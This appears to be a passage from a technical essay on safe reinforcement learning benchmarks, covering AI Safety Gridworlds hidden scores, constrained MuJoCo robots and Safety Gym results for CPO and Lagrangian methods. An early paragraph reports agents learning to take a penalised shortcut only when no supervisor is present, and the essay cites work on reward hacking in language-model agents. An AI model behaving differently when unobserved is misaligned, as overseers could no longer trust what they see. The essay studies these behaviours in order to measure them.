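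The hidden score measures how the agent handles harm it was not told about, so it can expose a gap in the training signal. If the designers had shown the agent a cost for pushing the box into a corner, a constrained algorithm could have avoided doing so, and the test would have measured how well the algorithm obeys a cost. In another of the gridworlds, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only in the half of the episodes when a supervisor is present. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. A cost signal with the same gap would be zero in those episodes, so the agent would look safe.

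This partly answers the earlier objection that benchmarks grade agents on the same costs used in training. But people also write the hidden score, and they can leave something out of it too.

Leike and colleagues defend grading an agent on a score it cannot observe, which may seem unfair, by pointing out that real reward functions are often incomplete. They say a good solution would use general principles, such as a preference for reversible actions, or ask people for feedback. They would not count training an agent on the hidden score as progress. They also argue that specification problems deserve priority, because an agent that maximizes reward has an incentive to become more robust but none to correct a faulty reward.

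Island Navigation's classification doesn't match its released code. Leike and colleagues list it as a robustness problem, with a hidden score identical to the reward, but in the code the penalty of 50 for entering the water appears only in the hidden score. An agent that walks straight into the water gets a return of −3 and a hidden score of −53. An agent that wanders safely for 100 steps gets −100 on both, so drowning at once scores higher on either measure. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that stays safe by doing nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

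### What it cannot measure about constrained algorithms

A constrained algorithm needs a cost it can observe and a threshold to meet, and a hidden score provides neither. In the box environment, a Lagrangian method would therefore behave like an ordinary agent, and its poor score would not measure how well it handles constraints. Island Navigation avoids this problem only because the agent can observe its distance to the water.

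The hidden score also doesn't show whether an agent met a limit, because it combines success and safety in a single number. On the island, an agent that takes the four-move route but drowns within three moves in 4% of episodes has an average hidden score of 42.04, while an agent that always arrives safely after eight moves scores 42. The less safe agent scores slightly higher because a fixed penalty of 50 determines how many extra steps count as much as one drowning. Ray and colleagues see the same weakness in adding penalties to a reward. The more useful safety measure in the 2017 experiment was the plain count of steps into the water, which covered all of training.

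### A permitted rate and a ban

The same training run can meet the rover standard and fail the island's. Island episodes last at most 100 steps, so a million steps contain at least 10,000 episodes. An agent that drowned 100 times in those million steps would have failed in at most 1% of its episodes. That would satisfy the stricter of the two rover limits, if one applied it to training, but it would break the island's rule 100 times.

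A ban on crashes would not work well in Mars Rover. The rover can slip at any moment, and a long enough series of slips will carry it into a rock from almost anywhere, so no policy that keeps it driving can guarantee zero crashes. A ban is feasible in Island Navigation because the agent always moves as intended. Permitting some rate of violations there would be pointless for the trained agent, because the best route is already safe.

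A ban on entering the water during training also rules out learning about the danger by trial and error. With a threshold of zero, the multiplier in a Lagrangian method can only rise, and it starts to rise only after the agent has entered the water and broken the rule. To avoid this violation, an algorithm needs some knowledge beforehand, such as what the distance reading means.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

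Researchers still use Island Navigation, although both environments date from the field's early history. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses four versions in its experiments, with different start, goal and water positions. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* uses it to test rewards generated from logical rules, with 100 for staying out of the water and 50 for reaching the goal. The software library MASA adapts it as an ordinary cost-signal task. In MASA's *Island Navigation*, entering the water has a visible reward of −50 and a cost of 1, and the sample code in MASA's *Safety Gridworlds* sets the cost threshold to zero.

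*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the wider set of gridworlds, including Island Navigation, with language-model agents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* covers five of the other gridworlds. Its language-model agents receive the layout and the rules of movement but no mention of safety or the hidden score, and must learn from experience what is dangerous.

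The rover grid of Tessler and colleagues seems to have dropped out of use, although the rover theme is still popular. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a 10-by-10 grid with three obstacles that the rover can detect only from a neighboring cell. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), a robot on a 4-by-5 grid can fall into a crater and climb out, at a penalty of 10 in its reward. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain and treats slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe, which rules out a sixth of the cells. Its algorithm explored this map without any violations, which meets the standard that Leike and colleagues set for Island Navigation.

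## Swimmer and Hopper with a cost for exceeding actuator limits

Montenegro and colleagues added a cost signal to two simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, in the same 2024 paper as the seven-by-seven grid. The agent controls each robot by picking a number for each motor, and it incurs a cost when it picks one that the motor cannot deliver. Montenegro and colleagues used this signal to compare a limit on average cost with limits on rare high costs.

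Both robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies move under applied forces. Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented it in 2012. Swimmer is a chain of three segments that propels itself through a fluid with two motors. Hopper is a single leg with three motors that has to hop forward. The agent observes eight numbers about Swimmer's position and speed, or eleven about Hopper's, and earns reward mainly for moving forward. Its action is one torque per motor, and each torque has to lie between −1 and 1.

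A Swimmer episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. Montenegro and colleagues used 100. The documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, gives 0.04 seconds as the default time between Swimmer's actions, so each of their episodes lasts about four seconds.

### The clipping cost

A motor that receives a command beyond its limit delivers only the limit, a state that engineers call actuator saturation. The modified environments reproduce this by clipping, which replaces any torque outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value. If $a_t$ is the commanded action, the cost at step $t$ is

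$$c_t = \lVert a_t - \text{clip}(a_t) \rVert_2,$$

the straight-line distance between the command and its clipped version. Only the clipped action then reaches the simulator.

If the agent commands (1.6, −0.4) on Swimmer, the clipped action is (1, −0.4), the excess is (0.6, 0), and the cost is 0.6. If it commands (1.6, −1.8), the excess is (0.6, −0.8) and the cost is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$.

The clipping cost grows with the size of the violation, unlike the cost on the grid, which is either 0 or 1. It also has no upper bound, but the theory in the same paper assumes that the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, so the convergence proof doesn't strictly cover these robots.

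### A violation with no effect on the motion

The commands (1, −0.4), (1.6, −0.4) and (5, −0.4) all move Swimmer in exactly the same way. Adding a final step that clips any policy's output to the limits therefore reduces the cost to zero without changing the robot's path or return. So if the agent can use any policy, the best return at zero cost equals the best return with no constraint. This differs from the grid, where an agent gained something by crossing the wall.

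Many standard agents would avoid the clipping cost automatically. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that common implementations end the policy network with a hyperbolic tangent, which maps every number to one between −1 and 1. This output is then scaled to the allowed range, so the cost would be zero even for a robot thrashing about at nearly full torque.

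The policies that Montenegro and colleagues trained have no such final step. Each torque is a weighted sum of the state readings, with 16 weights for Swimmer and 33 for Hopper, and random noise is added to the torques or the weights. With a policy this simple, exceeding the limit can increase the reward. Suppose one torque has a limit of 1 and depends on a single joint reading that varies between 0 and 1. With a weight of 2.5, a reading of 0.2 produces a torque of 0.5, and any reading above 0.4 produces full torque. To remove all the excess, the agent has to lower the weight to 1, which also weakens the robot's response to readings that were already within the limit. A reading of 0.2 then produces a torque of only 0.2.

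The constraint can reduce the return in these experiments only because the policy cannot clip its own output. Adding one line of code to clip it would remove the conflict between the constraint and the return.

### How much of the allowance noise uses up

The cost threshold is 50 per episode on Swimmer and 100 on Hopper, or an average excess of 0.5 and 1 per step. Exploration noise may account for much of this. C-PGAE, the algorithm from the grid experiment, adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each torque at every step. If the torque is zero before noise, the noisy command exceeds a motor's limits on about 32% of steps, and the excess averages 0.167 over all steps. For Swimmer's two motors, the expected cost is 0.31 per step. This is slightly less than the sum of their average excesses, 0.333, because the cost is a straight-line distance, which is shorter than the sum when both motors exceed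 their limits on the same step. Over 100 steps, a Swimmer policy that outputs zero torque before noise therefore has an expected cost of 31 out of the permitted 50. The same calculation for Hopper's three motors gives 0.44 per step, or 44 out of 100.

No other choice of average torque gives a lower figure, because moving the average toward one limit adds more excess on that side than it removes on the other. A policy whose average torque is at the limit for both of Swimmer's motors at every step would incur a cost of about 72 with this noise, well over the threshold, even though torques at the limit are permitted. Without the noise, its cost would be zero. The threshold therefore restricts how hard the robot can swim during training, but mainly as a side effect of the noise.

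In 2025, Montenegro and colleagues proved a bound on the gap that results from switching the noise off after training. The bound grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. Less noise would narrow the gap, but they warn that it may also slow learning.

Their second algorithm, C-PGPE, instead explores by drawing a random set of weights at the start of each episode and then acting on them without further randomness. If the weights are close to zero, the torques are too, and the cost can fall almost to zero.

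### The usual control penalty

Ordinary MuJoCo tasks already subtract a small control penalty from the reward. Montenegro and colleagues describe this penalty as proportional to the action's deviation from its bounds, which would make it similar to their cost. The Farama Foundation's documentation instead defines Swimmer's penalty as 0.0001 times the sum of the squared torques, which penalizes every nonzero torque, including permitted ones. For example, applying the maximum permitted torque to both motors gives a penalty of 0.0002 but a clipping cost of zero.

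The discrepancy doesn't affect the training results, but it does affect how to interpret them. A robot can run its motors at their limits for a whole episode without incurring any cost, although Montenegro and colleagues say that the cost represents the energy of the control actions. A designer who wants to limit effort could start from the Farama Foundation's *MO-Swimmer*, which returns the reward for forward speed and the control cost as separate numbers.

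### Limits on rare high costs

Each algorithm trained policies under four kinds of constraint. Three are defined as before, and the fourth, mean-variance, uses the mean episodic cost plus half its variance.

| Constraint | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Average episodic cost | at most 50 | at most 100 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% of episodes | at most 50 | at most 100 |
| Mean plus half the variance | at most 50 | at most 100 |
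| Chance of an episode reaching the stated cost | 50, at most 5% | 100, at most 5% |

Montenegro and colleagues trained the policies in five separate runs of 3,000 iterations, with 100 episodes per iteration. They then recorded the costs of 100 episodes with the learned policies.

On Swimmer, C-PGPE's costs always stayed below 50. They were lower under the three risk constraints than under the limit on average cost, and lowest under conditional value at risk, while returns were similar under all four. C-PGAE's costs differed less between constraints. Conditional value at risk and the chance constraint gave costs similar to those under the average-cost limit, while mean-variance gave the lowest costs but a poor return.

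The results on Hopper were more mixed. With C-PGPE, all three risk constraints reduced costs considerably. Conditional value at risk and mean-variance gave the lowest costs but also low returns, while the chance constraint kept a high return. With C-PGAE, the chance constraint gave the lowest costs. Conditional value at risk kept the good return obtained with the average-cost constraint, and mean-variance led to higher costs than that constraint.

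The C-PGPE result on Swimmer is weaker evidence than it looks that risk constraints make a robot safer with little loss of return. If every episode has a cost below 50 under the average-cost constraint, that policy already satisfies the limits on conditional value at risk and on the chance of reaching 50, so neither limit required the further reduction in cost. The reduction may instead come from the training process, for example from a multiplier that overshot early on, as may have happened on the grid. The nearly unchanged returns also fit the design of the cost, since much of the excess actuation does not help the robot.

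The noise may explain why C-PGAE's results on Swimmer are so close together. With noise alone, the episodic cost has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If a trained policy has a standard deviation of 5 and its costs follow a bell curve, the four constraints allow these average costs:

| Constraint on Swimmer | Highest permitted average cost |
|---|---|
| Average cost | 50 |
| Chance | about 42 |
| Conditional value at risk | about 40 |
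| Mean-variance | 37.5 |

Noise already accounts for 31, so all four policies must fall within a narrow band. Mean-variance leaves the least room for useful torque, which is consistent with its low cost and poor return. It is also sensitive to the scale of the cost, because it adds a squared quantity to an unsquared one. A standard deviation of 10 would use the entire allowance on Swimmer and half of it on Hopper.

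Differences in step size complicate the comparison between constraints for C-PGAE. On Swimmer, the policy's initial step size was ten times smaller under the risk constraints than under the average-cost constraint, and the multiplier's was ten times larger. On Hopper, the policy's step size for mean-variance was a hundredth of that for average cost. This could explain why mean-variance gave higher costs there, even though it is never a looser constraint than average cost at the same threshold. C-PGPE's results are a better test because, on each robot, its policy and multiplier step sizes were the same under all four constraints. Montenegro and colleagues note that their convergence guarantees do not extend to risk constraints in general.

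### A limit on average torque

Tessler and colleagues had earlier trained six MuJoCo robots with the stated aim of prolonging the life of their motors. The cost at each step was the amount of torque the agent applied, and its average over the episode had to stay below 25%. Because the limit is on the average and not the total, a robot cannot meet it simply by falling early.

"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" compares RCPO, a Lagrangian method, with fixed penalties of 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 per unit of torque. Both approaches used PPO to learn the policy over one million steps. The table gives return and average torque. For the fixed penalties, it shows the highest return among those that met the torque limit.

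| Robot | No penalty | Best fixed penalty within the limit | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 at 30.4% | 11.7 at 2.4% | 72.7 at 24.0% |
| Walker2d | 3,364.1 at 24.6% | 823.5 at 13.6% | 591.6 at 25.2% |
| Hopper | 2,610.7 at 31.5% | 865.9 at 15.7% | 1,138.5 at 26.0% |
| Humanoid | 617.1 at 28.6% | none | 606.1 at 24.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,989.5 at 37.8% | −0.4 at 13.9% | 1,547.1 at 26.7% |
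| Ant | 1,313.1 at 36.7% | 1,012.2 at 16.6% | 1,031.5 at 15.2% |

RCPO finished slightly above the limit on three of the six robots, a result Tessler and colleagues call near feasible. Its clearest successes were on Swimmer, where it kept 77% of the unconstrained return, and Humanoid, where it kept 98%. On Humanoid, none of the fixed penalties kept the cost within the limit.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge Walker2d as an exception. The unconstrained baseline already used less than 25% torque, so a limit at that level should not have reduced the return. RCPO lost more than four fifths of the return and still ended just over the limit. A plausible reason is again that the multiplier overshot early in training, and the policy then settled into a poor way of walking.

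The comparison with fixed penalties is also rather coarse. On HalfCheetah, a penalty of 0.00001 left torque at 40.8%, and a penalty of 0.1 stopped the robot from making progress. Nobody tried the four orders of magnitude in between, where a good fixed penalty might well lie. The experiment does show that one penalty doesn't suit every robot, since at 0.1 Ant kept most of its return while HalfCheetah lost all of it.

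### Limits on every action

A limit on average torque still allows individual actions to exceed 25%. Kasaura and colleagues tested a stricter rule, under which every action must satisfy a known limit from the first step of training. They ran 13 variants of two popular learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, with ten seeds per setting. Their robots were Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints.

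One of the limits on Hopper concerns mechanical power, which is torque times the speed at which the joint turns:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \max(w_i a_i,\, 0) \le 10,$$

where $a_i$ is the torque on joint $i$ and $w_i$ its angular velocity. The same torque can therefore be permitted at low speed and forbidden at high speed. On Reacher, one limit requires the squares of the two torques to sum to at most 0.05.

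Most of the methods correct a forbidden action before the robot carries it out, often by replacing it with the nearest permitted one. Under the Reacher limit, the command (1.6, −0.4) would become about (0.22, −0.05). Since the executed actions always comply, the benchmark compares returns and computing time rather than violations.

On Hopper with a power limit, the choice of method made little difference. The 11 methods tested at the normal batch size had average returns between 3,151 and 3,354. In a second setting, which limits power together with a weighted sum of squared torques, returns ranged from 987 to 3,300. The lowest-scoring method trains its critic on corrected actions but updates the policy as if no correction took place. Its critic therefore learns little about the forbidden actions that the policy keeps proposing. A simpler method, which treats the correction as part of the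 environment and trains the critic on the proposed action, reached 3,179 with TD3 and 3,257 with SAC.

Correction, like clipping, can turn many forbidden commands into the same executed action. A small change to the command then has no effect, and the agent gets no information about which way to adjust it. To reduce this problem, Kasaura and colleagues added a penalty for proposing forbidden actions to some of their methods. For the range from −1 to 1, their penalty for linear limits has the same formula as the clipping cost. They use it to aid training, whereas Montenegro and colleagues use it as a constraint, requiring it to stay below a threshold.

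The penalty often improved returns. It raised the return of the method with the mismatched critic from −4.65 to 9.90 under the squared-torque limit on Reacher, and the simpler TD3 method's return from 17.81 to 19.70. The return fell from 3,257 to 2,992 with SAC in the harder Hopper setting, but the standard error of 300 makes this difference hard to interpret.

More elaborate corrections did not clearly justify their extra computation. Methods that solve an optimization problem inside the policy network were so slow that Kasaura and colleagues tested them on the MuJoCo robots only with batches of 16 samples. On HalfCheetah with a power limit, these methods achieved returns of 7,053 and 7,306, compared with 8,059 for the simple SAC method with the same batch size. I expect the simple method to be a sensible starting point for most new projects, and Kasaura and colleagues also recommend trying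 it first.

### Which limit would protect a motor

The heat in an electric motor's windings grows with the square of the current, and so roughly with the square of the torque. The following commands to a single motor, each lasting 100 steps, show what the different measures pick up:

| Command | Clipping cost | Average torque | Average squared torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 on every step | 60 | 100% | 1 |
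| 1 on every step | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 on every fourth step, otherwise 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 on every step | 0 | 25% | 0.0625 |

The clipping cost distinguishes only between the first two commands, even though both make the motor produce the same torque. It could still indicate that a controller relies on saturation, which matters because a motor at its limit has no torque left to resist a push. But a command of exactly 1 has zero clipping cost and also leaves no torque in reserve.

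Average torque is much closer to what wears a motor out, but it is the same for the last two commands, even though one produces four times as much heat as the other. Limiting the average squared torque would correct this. Neither limit prevents a short burst that strips a gear or overloads the power supply. Preventing such bursts requires a limit on each action, such as a maximum torque of 0.5, which would block the first three commands.

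A real robot would probably need both a cumulative limit and a limit on each action, because overheating builds up over time, while one bad step can break a gear. Only the limit on each action protects the motor during training. It is also comparatively easy to enforce, because the engineer can specify it in advance and check it from the current state and command, without predicting where the robot will end up.

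## Safety Gym: robots among hazards

An engineer can check a torque limit before the motor turns, but whether a robot will hit something also depends on its surroundings. Swimmer and Hopper have no obstacles. In Safety Gym, the suite that Ray and colleagues published alongside their case for separate costs, a robot has to cross a cluttered space to do its task. OpenAI designed the suite to measure progress toward agents that respect safety limits while they train, according to its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019).

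### Robots, tasks and clutter

The suite has three robots, all simulated in MuJoCo. Point slides over a flat plane, with one motor for driving and one for turning. Car has two driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so it has to coordinate both motors even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo to stay on its feet and move a little when given random commands.

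Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal, it moves into a marked circle. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it moves a box into the circle. After each success, the environment picks a new target without changing the rest of the scene, so the robot makes a series of short trips in each 1,000-step episode.

Five kinds of object can make these trips unsafe:

| Object | What it is | What incurs a cost |
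|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground with no physical substance | Being inside it |
| Vase | A small, light block | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed barrier | Touching it |
| Button | A fixed button, one of several | Pressing one that is not the current target |
| Gremlin | A block that keeps moving in a circle | Touching it |

The nine combinations of robot and task each come in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects and is for checking that an agent can do the task. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 environments of the benchmark proper. For the Goal task, which Safety-Gymnasium inherited from Safety Gym, the Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists eight hazards and one vase at level 1, in a square three units wide, and ten hazards and ten vases at level 2, in a square four units wide. Hazards are therefore slightly sparser at level 2, and the extra clutter comes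 from the vases. Hitting a vase incurs a cost only at level 2.

The robots detect objects with a simulated version of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The default version, pseudo-lidar, calculates the direction and distance of each object in the scene instead of using beams. In the Goal task, it divides the circle around the robot into 16 sectors and gives each a reading from 0 to 1. The reading is 0 when nothing is in range and rises as the nearest object gets closer. A little of each reading carries over into the neighboring sectors, so the readings don't jump when an object crosses a boundary. Each kind of object has its own set of readings.

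Safety Gym's simulated sensors are much better than real ones. Each type of object has its own readings, so a pillar cannot hide a gremlin behind it, and the agent never has to work out whether a shape is a hazard or a goal. The suite's main program, *engine.py*, calculates the readings from the objects' positions but not their sizes, so the agent has to learn from the costs how wide a hazard is. If someone doubled the hazards' radius after training, the readings would stay the same and the robot would cut across their new edges.

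At the start of every episode, Safety Gym places the robot, the target and the obstacles at new random positions. It rejects any position too close to an object already placed, and after 100 failed attempts it discards the whole layout and starts again. It also checks that the robot starts with a cost of zero. A training run of 10 million steps contains 10,000 layouts, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route, as it could on the seven-by-seven grid.

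Safety Gym adds 1 to the random seed at each reset, so two copies of an environment seeded with 0 and 1 go through the same layouts, one episode apart. To keep the layouts from a 10,000-episode training run out of the test set, test seeds need to be at least 10,000 away from the training seeds.

### One step of PointGoal1

In PointGoal1, the Point robot does the Goal task at level 1. The agent receives 48 lidar readings, 16 each for the goal, the hazards and the vase, plus readings from the robot's motion sensors. It outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for driving and one for turning. The simulator then advances ten physics steps by default, and the environment calculates a reward and a cost.

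The reward is the distance the robot has gained on the goal:

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}}),$$

with a bonus on any step when it reaches the goal. Both $\beta$ and the bonus are 1 by default. Suppose the robot starts the step 1.20 units from the goal, ends it 1.18 units away, and is now inside a hazard while touching the vase. The reward is 0.02. The cost information is

`{'cost_hazards': 1.0, 'cost': 1.0}`

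The first entry is the cost from hazards alone, and the second is the combined cost. The vase has no entry because its constraint is off in level 1. If the robot had made the same move outside the hazard, the reward would still have been 0.02 and both entries would have been zero.

At level 2, the combined cost can be less than the sum of the separate cost entries. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), an adapter for the company's own learning library, lists seven possible safety entries, including three for vases: contact, displacement and velocity. If a robot inside a hazard knocks a vase, the entries for hazards, vase contact and vase velocity can all be 1. The combined cost is still 1, because the benchmark environments use an indicator cost, which is 1 if anything unsafe happens during the step and 0 otherwise.

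The reward formula also determines how much reward the agent gives up by avoiding hazards. Over a trip, the distance terms sum to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever the route. Driving around a hazard therefore earns as much per trip as driving through it, but it takes longer, so the robot fits fewer trips into its 1,000 steps. An agent that ignores the cost signal has a reason to cut through hazards, though a weaker one than if detours also reduced the reward per trip.

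### Scoring a training run

Ray and colleagues express all the safety requirements as one constraint, which is that the average episodic cost, counted with the combined indicator, must be at most 25. For each run, they record the final return and final episodic cost of the trained policy, along with the cost rate over the whole of training, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a run with an average episodic cost of 25 has a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025.

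Raw scores are hard to average across environments, since a good return in Push is far lower than in Goal. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each run's return and cost rate by those of an unconstrained baseline trained with PPO in the same environment. For the final cost they compare only the amounts above the threshold:

$$\text{normalized violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - 25)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - 25}.$$

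The denominator has a tiny minimum value to prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means that the agent exceeded the threshold by as much as the baseline did. The same excess can produce different scores depending on the baseline's cost. An agent with a final cost of 32 scores 0.2 where the baseline's cost is 60, but 0.04 where it is 200.

Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the cost threshold above any agent that does not. If two agents both meet it after equally long training, one dominates the other when it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. Otherwise, they leave the two unranked. To compare algorithms, they apply the same rule to average normalized scores and count a violation within noise of zero as meeting the threshold.

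Ranking agents on safety first puts a robot that never moves above one that reaches dozens of goals with an average cost of 26. The layout generator starts the robot clear of every hazard and leaves room for the gremlins' paths, so if it stays still, its cost and return are both about zero. A strict limit requires this ranking, but it means that a low violation score is an achievement only if the return is also respectable.

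### Cost rate and its rivals

Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "potentially controversial". They chose it mainly because a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events. The rate is also easier to interpret than a total and allows rough comparisons between runs of different lengths. These comparisons are only rough because a longer run averages high early costs over more steps. A run with a cost rate of 0.1 for its first million steps and 0.02 afterward averages 0.06 after two million steps and 0.028 after ten million.

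They also considered counting only the cost above the threshold, and rejected it because equal amounts of cost typically carry equal risk, whichever side of the threshold they fall on. They acknowledge, however, that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that the steady one is clearly preferable. Four invented runs illustrate both points:

| Episodic cost during training | Cost rate | Average excess over 25 |
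|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0 for half of the run and 50 for half, in alternation | 0.025 | 12.5 |
| 100 for the first quarter, then 0 | 0.025 | 18.75 |

Cost rate is the same for the last three runs, and average excess is the same for the first two. Which measure is better depends on what the threshold means. If it marks an amount of harm that people have agreed to accept, only the excess matters. If someone picked it for convenience and every unsafe step does damage, cost rate is the better measure. The threshold of 25 looks more like the second case, which favors cost rate, the measure Ray and colleagues chose for their benchmark.

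The swings are common in practice. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows a Doggo agent whose cost oscillated around its limit throughout training. The paper explains this with control theory. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier responds to the running total of past violations, so it is still high after the cost has come down and still low when the cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues added a term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing, which damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations. They measured the improvement by summing the violations above the limit, the kind of measure that Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, had rejected.

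Theorists have the same concern about averages over training. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that all earlier guarantees for efficient Lagrangian-type methods let a very safe round cancel an unsafe one. They prove that, for an algorithm of this type, summed violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds even without such cancellation, so the average violation per round shrinks toward zero. For experiments, Tomilin and colleagues report average overshoot during training as a fraction of the budget, which would be 0.5 for the oscillating run in the table.

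None of these measures depends on how unsafe steps are spread within an episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes one that does, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It uses the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, as a share of the episode. EMCC takes the highest share in each batch of training episodes, then averages the worst tenth of the batches in each third of training.

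The clearest example uses a small custom test environment in which the agent approaches a forbidden circle. At the hardest level, the constrained algorithms CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. In an episode of the maximum 50 steps, these values correspond to about 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row.

EMCC has problems too. CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single one. This makes CPO look less safe than it was, so its lower score here is more convincing, but comparisons in which it scores higher are undermined. An agent can also score well by taking the shortest path straight through the forbidden area. Eckel and colleagues found one algorithm doing this, with a final cost of 9 against a limit of 5, and they advise reading EMCC together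 with the cost curve.

Other researchers count whole episodes. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) reports the number of dangerous episodes among 100 test episodes, which is easier to relate to an accident rate than an average is. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts how many training episodes reach the goal and how many do so without any violation, on the grounds that nobody can generally say how much extra cost a higher return would justify. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a later suite, measures the safety of the trained policy only, not safety during training.

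### Results over 18 environments

Ray and colleagues tested two ordinary algorithms, PPO and the older TRPO, which also limits how far the policy can change in one update. They tested each again with a Lagrange multiplier. The fifth algorithm was CPO, or constrained policy optimization, a version of TRPO that calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. The averages over all 18 environments were:

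| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation | Normalized cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the threshold, but their return was two thirds to three quarters lower than the baseline's. Their small violations may be mostly noise. The formula counts any excess over 25 but does not offset it with costs below 25, so a method whose final cost scatters evenly around 25 still has a positive average violation. If the baseline's cost were 125, a standard deviation of 6.5 around the threshold would be enough to produce an average violation of 0.026. CPO's violation of 0.593 is far too large to explain this way.

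Under the ranking rule, both Lagrangian methods beat CPO, but neither dominates the other because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. The comparison uses three seeds and hand-tuned settings, so the difference between the two is much less certain than their lead over CPO.

The averages hide large differences between robots:

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return | CPO violation |
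|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

With the Doggo robot, the Lagrangian methods kept violations low but made almost no progress on the tasks, although ordinary PPO learned to walk and reach goals. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn walking and safety together. This could happen if the penalty discourages movement before the robot has learned to walk, since a robot that stays still meets the limit.

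CPO's high average violation also comes largely from the Doggo robot, where it exceeded the cost threshold by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. On the Point robot, it matched PPO's return with about a third of the excess cost. That policy still exceeds the threshold, but a designer who treats safety as a preference rather than a strict requirement might well choose it.

Returns were also lower in the denser level 2 environments than in level 1, falling from 0.354 to 0.126 for PPO-Lagrangian and from 0.509 to 0.153 for TRPO-Lagrangian. For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six environments that needs about a fifth as many training steps as the full 18. The set is considerably easier because four of the six use the Point robot and only one uses Doggo. TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.565 on this set, compared with 0.331 on the full suite.

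### Why CPO lost its lead

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, had reported the opposite result. Its tests included a task of collecting green apples while avoiding red bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. OpenAI described the new finding as "overturning a previous result in the field". Achiam, who led the work on CPO, was also an author of the Safety Gym benchmark.

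CPO stayed above the cost threshold in virtually every Safety Gym environment, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. At each update, CPO predicts how small changes to the policy will affect return and cost, and picks the best change that it predicts will satisfy the limit. In Safety Gym, these predictions were apparently not accurate enough. Ray and colleagues infer that their environments are harder than the ones on which CPO had been tested before.

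The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, so this explanation is incomplete. The control-theory account from Stooke and colleagues suggests what is missing. CPO recalculates its penalty at each update without using earlier misses, so an error that recurs in the same direction can keep the cost too high indefinitely. A Lagrange multiplier keeps growing while the measured cost is above the limit, and eventually it outweighs the error. This accumulation also causes the overshoot seen in 2017. CPO's smoother path is an advantage on easy tasks, where its predictions are accurate, but the multiplier's ability to correct recurring errors matters more on hard tasks.

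The two comparisons also differ because Ray and colleagues left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 experiments had used to shape the cost. They also warn that none of their settings show an algorithm at its best. The 2019 result is therefore good evidence that CPO isn't reliably better than a simple multiplier, but weaker evidence that it is worse in general.

Later results on PointGoal1 are a reason for caution about all such rankings. Eckel and colleagues trained five constrained algorithms on the successor's version of the task, again with a limit of 25 and three seeds:

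| Algorithm | Final return | Final episodic cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1.57 | 27.07 | 0.05 |
| CPO | −0.36 | 42.6 | 0.01 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.73 | 57.07 | 0.06 |
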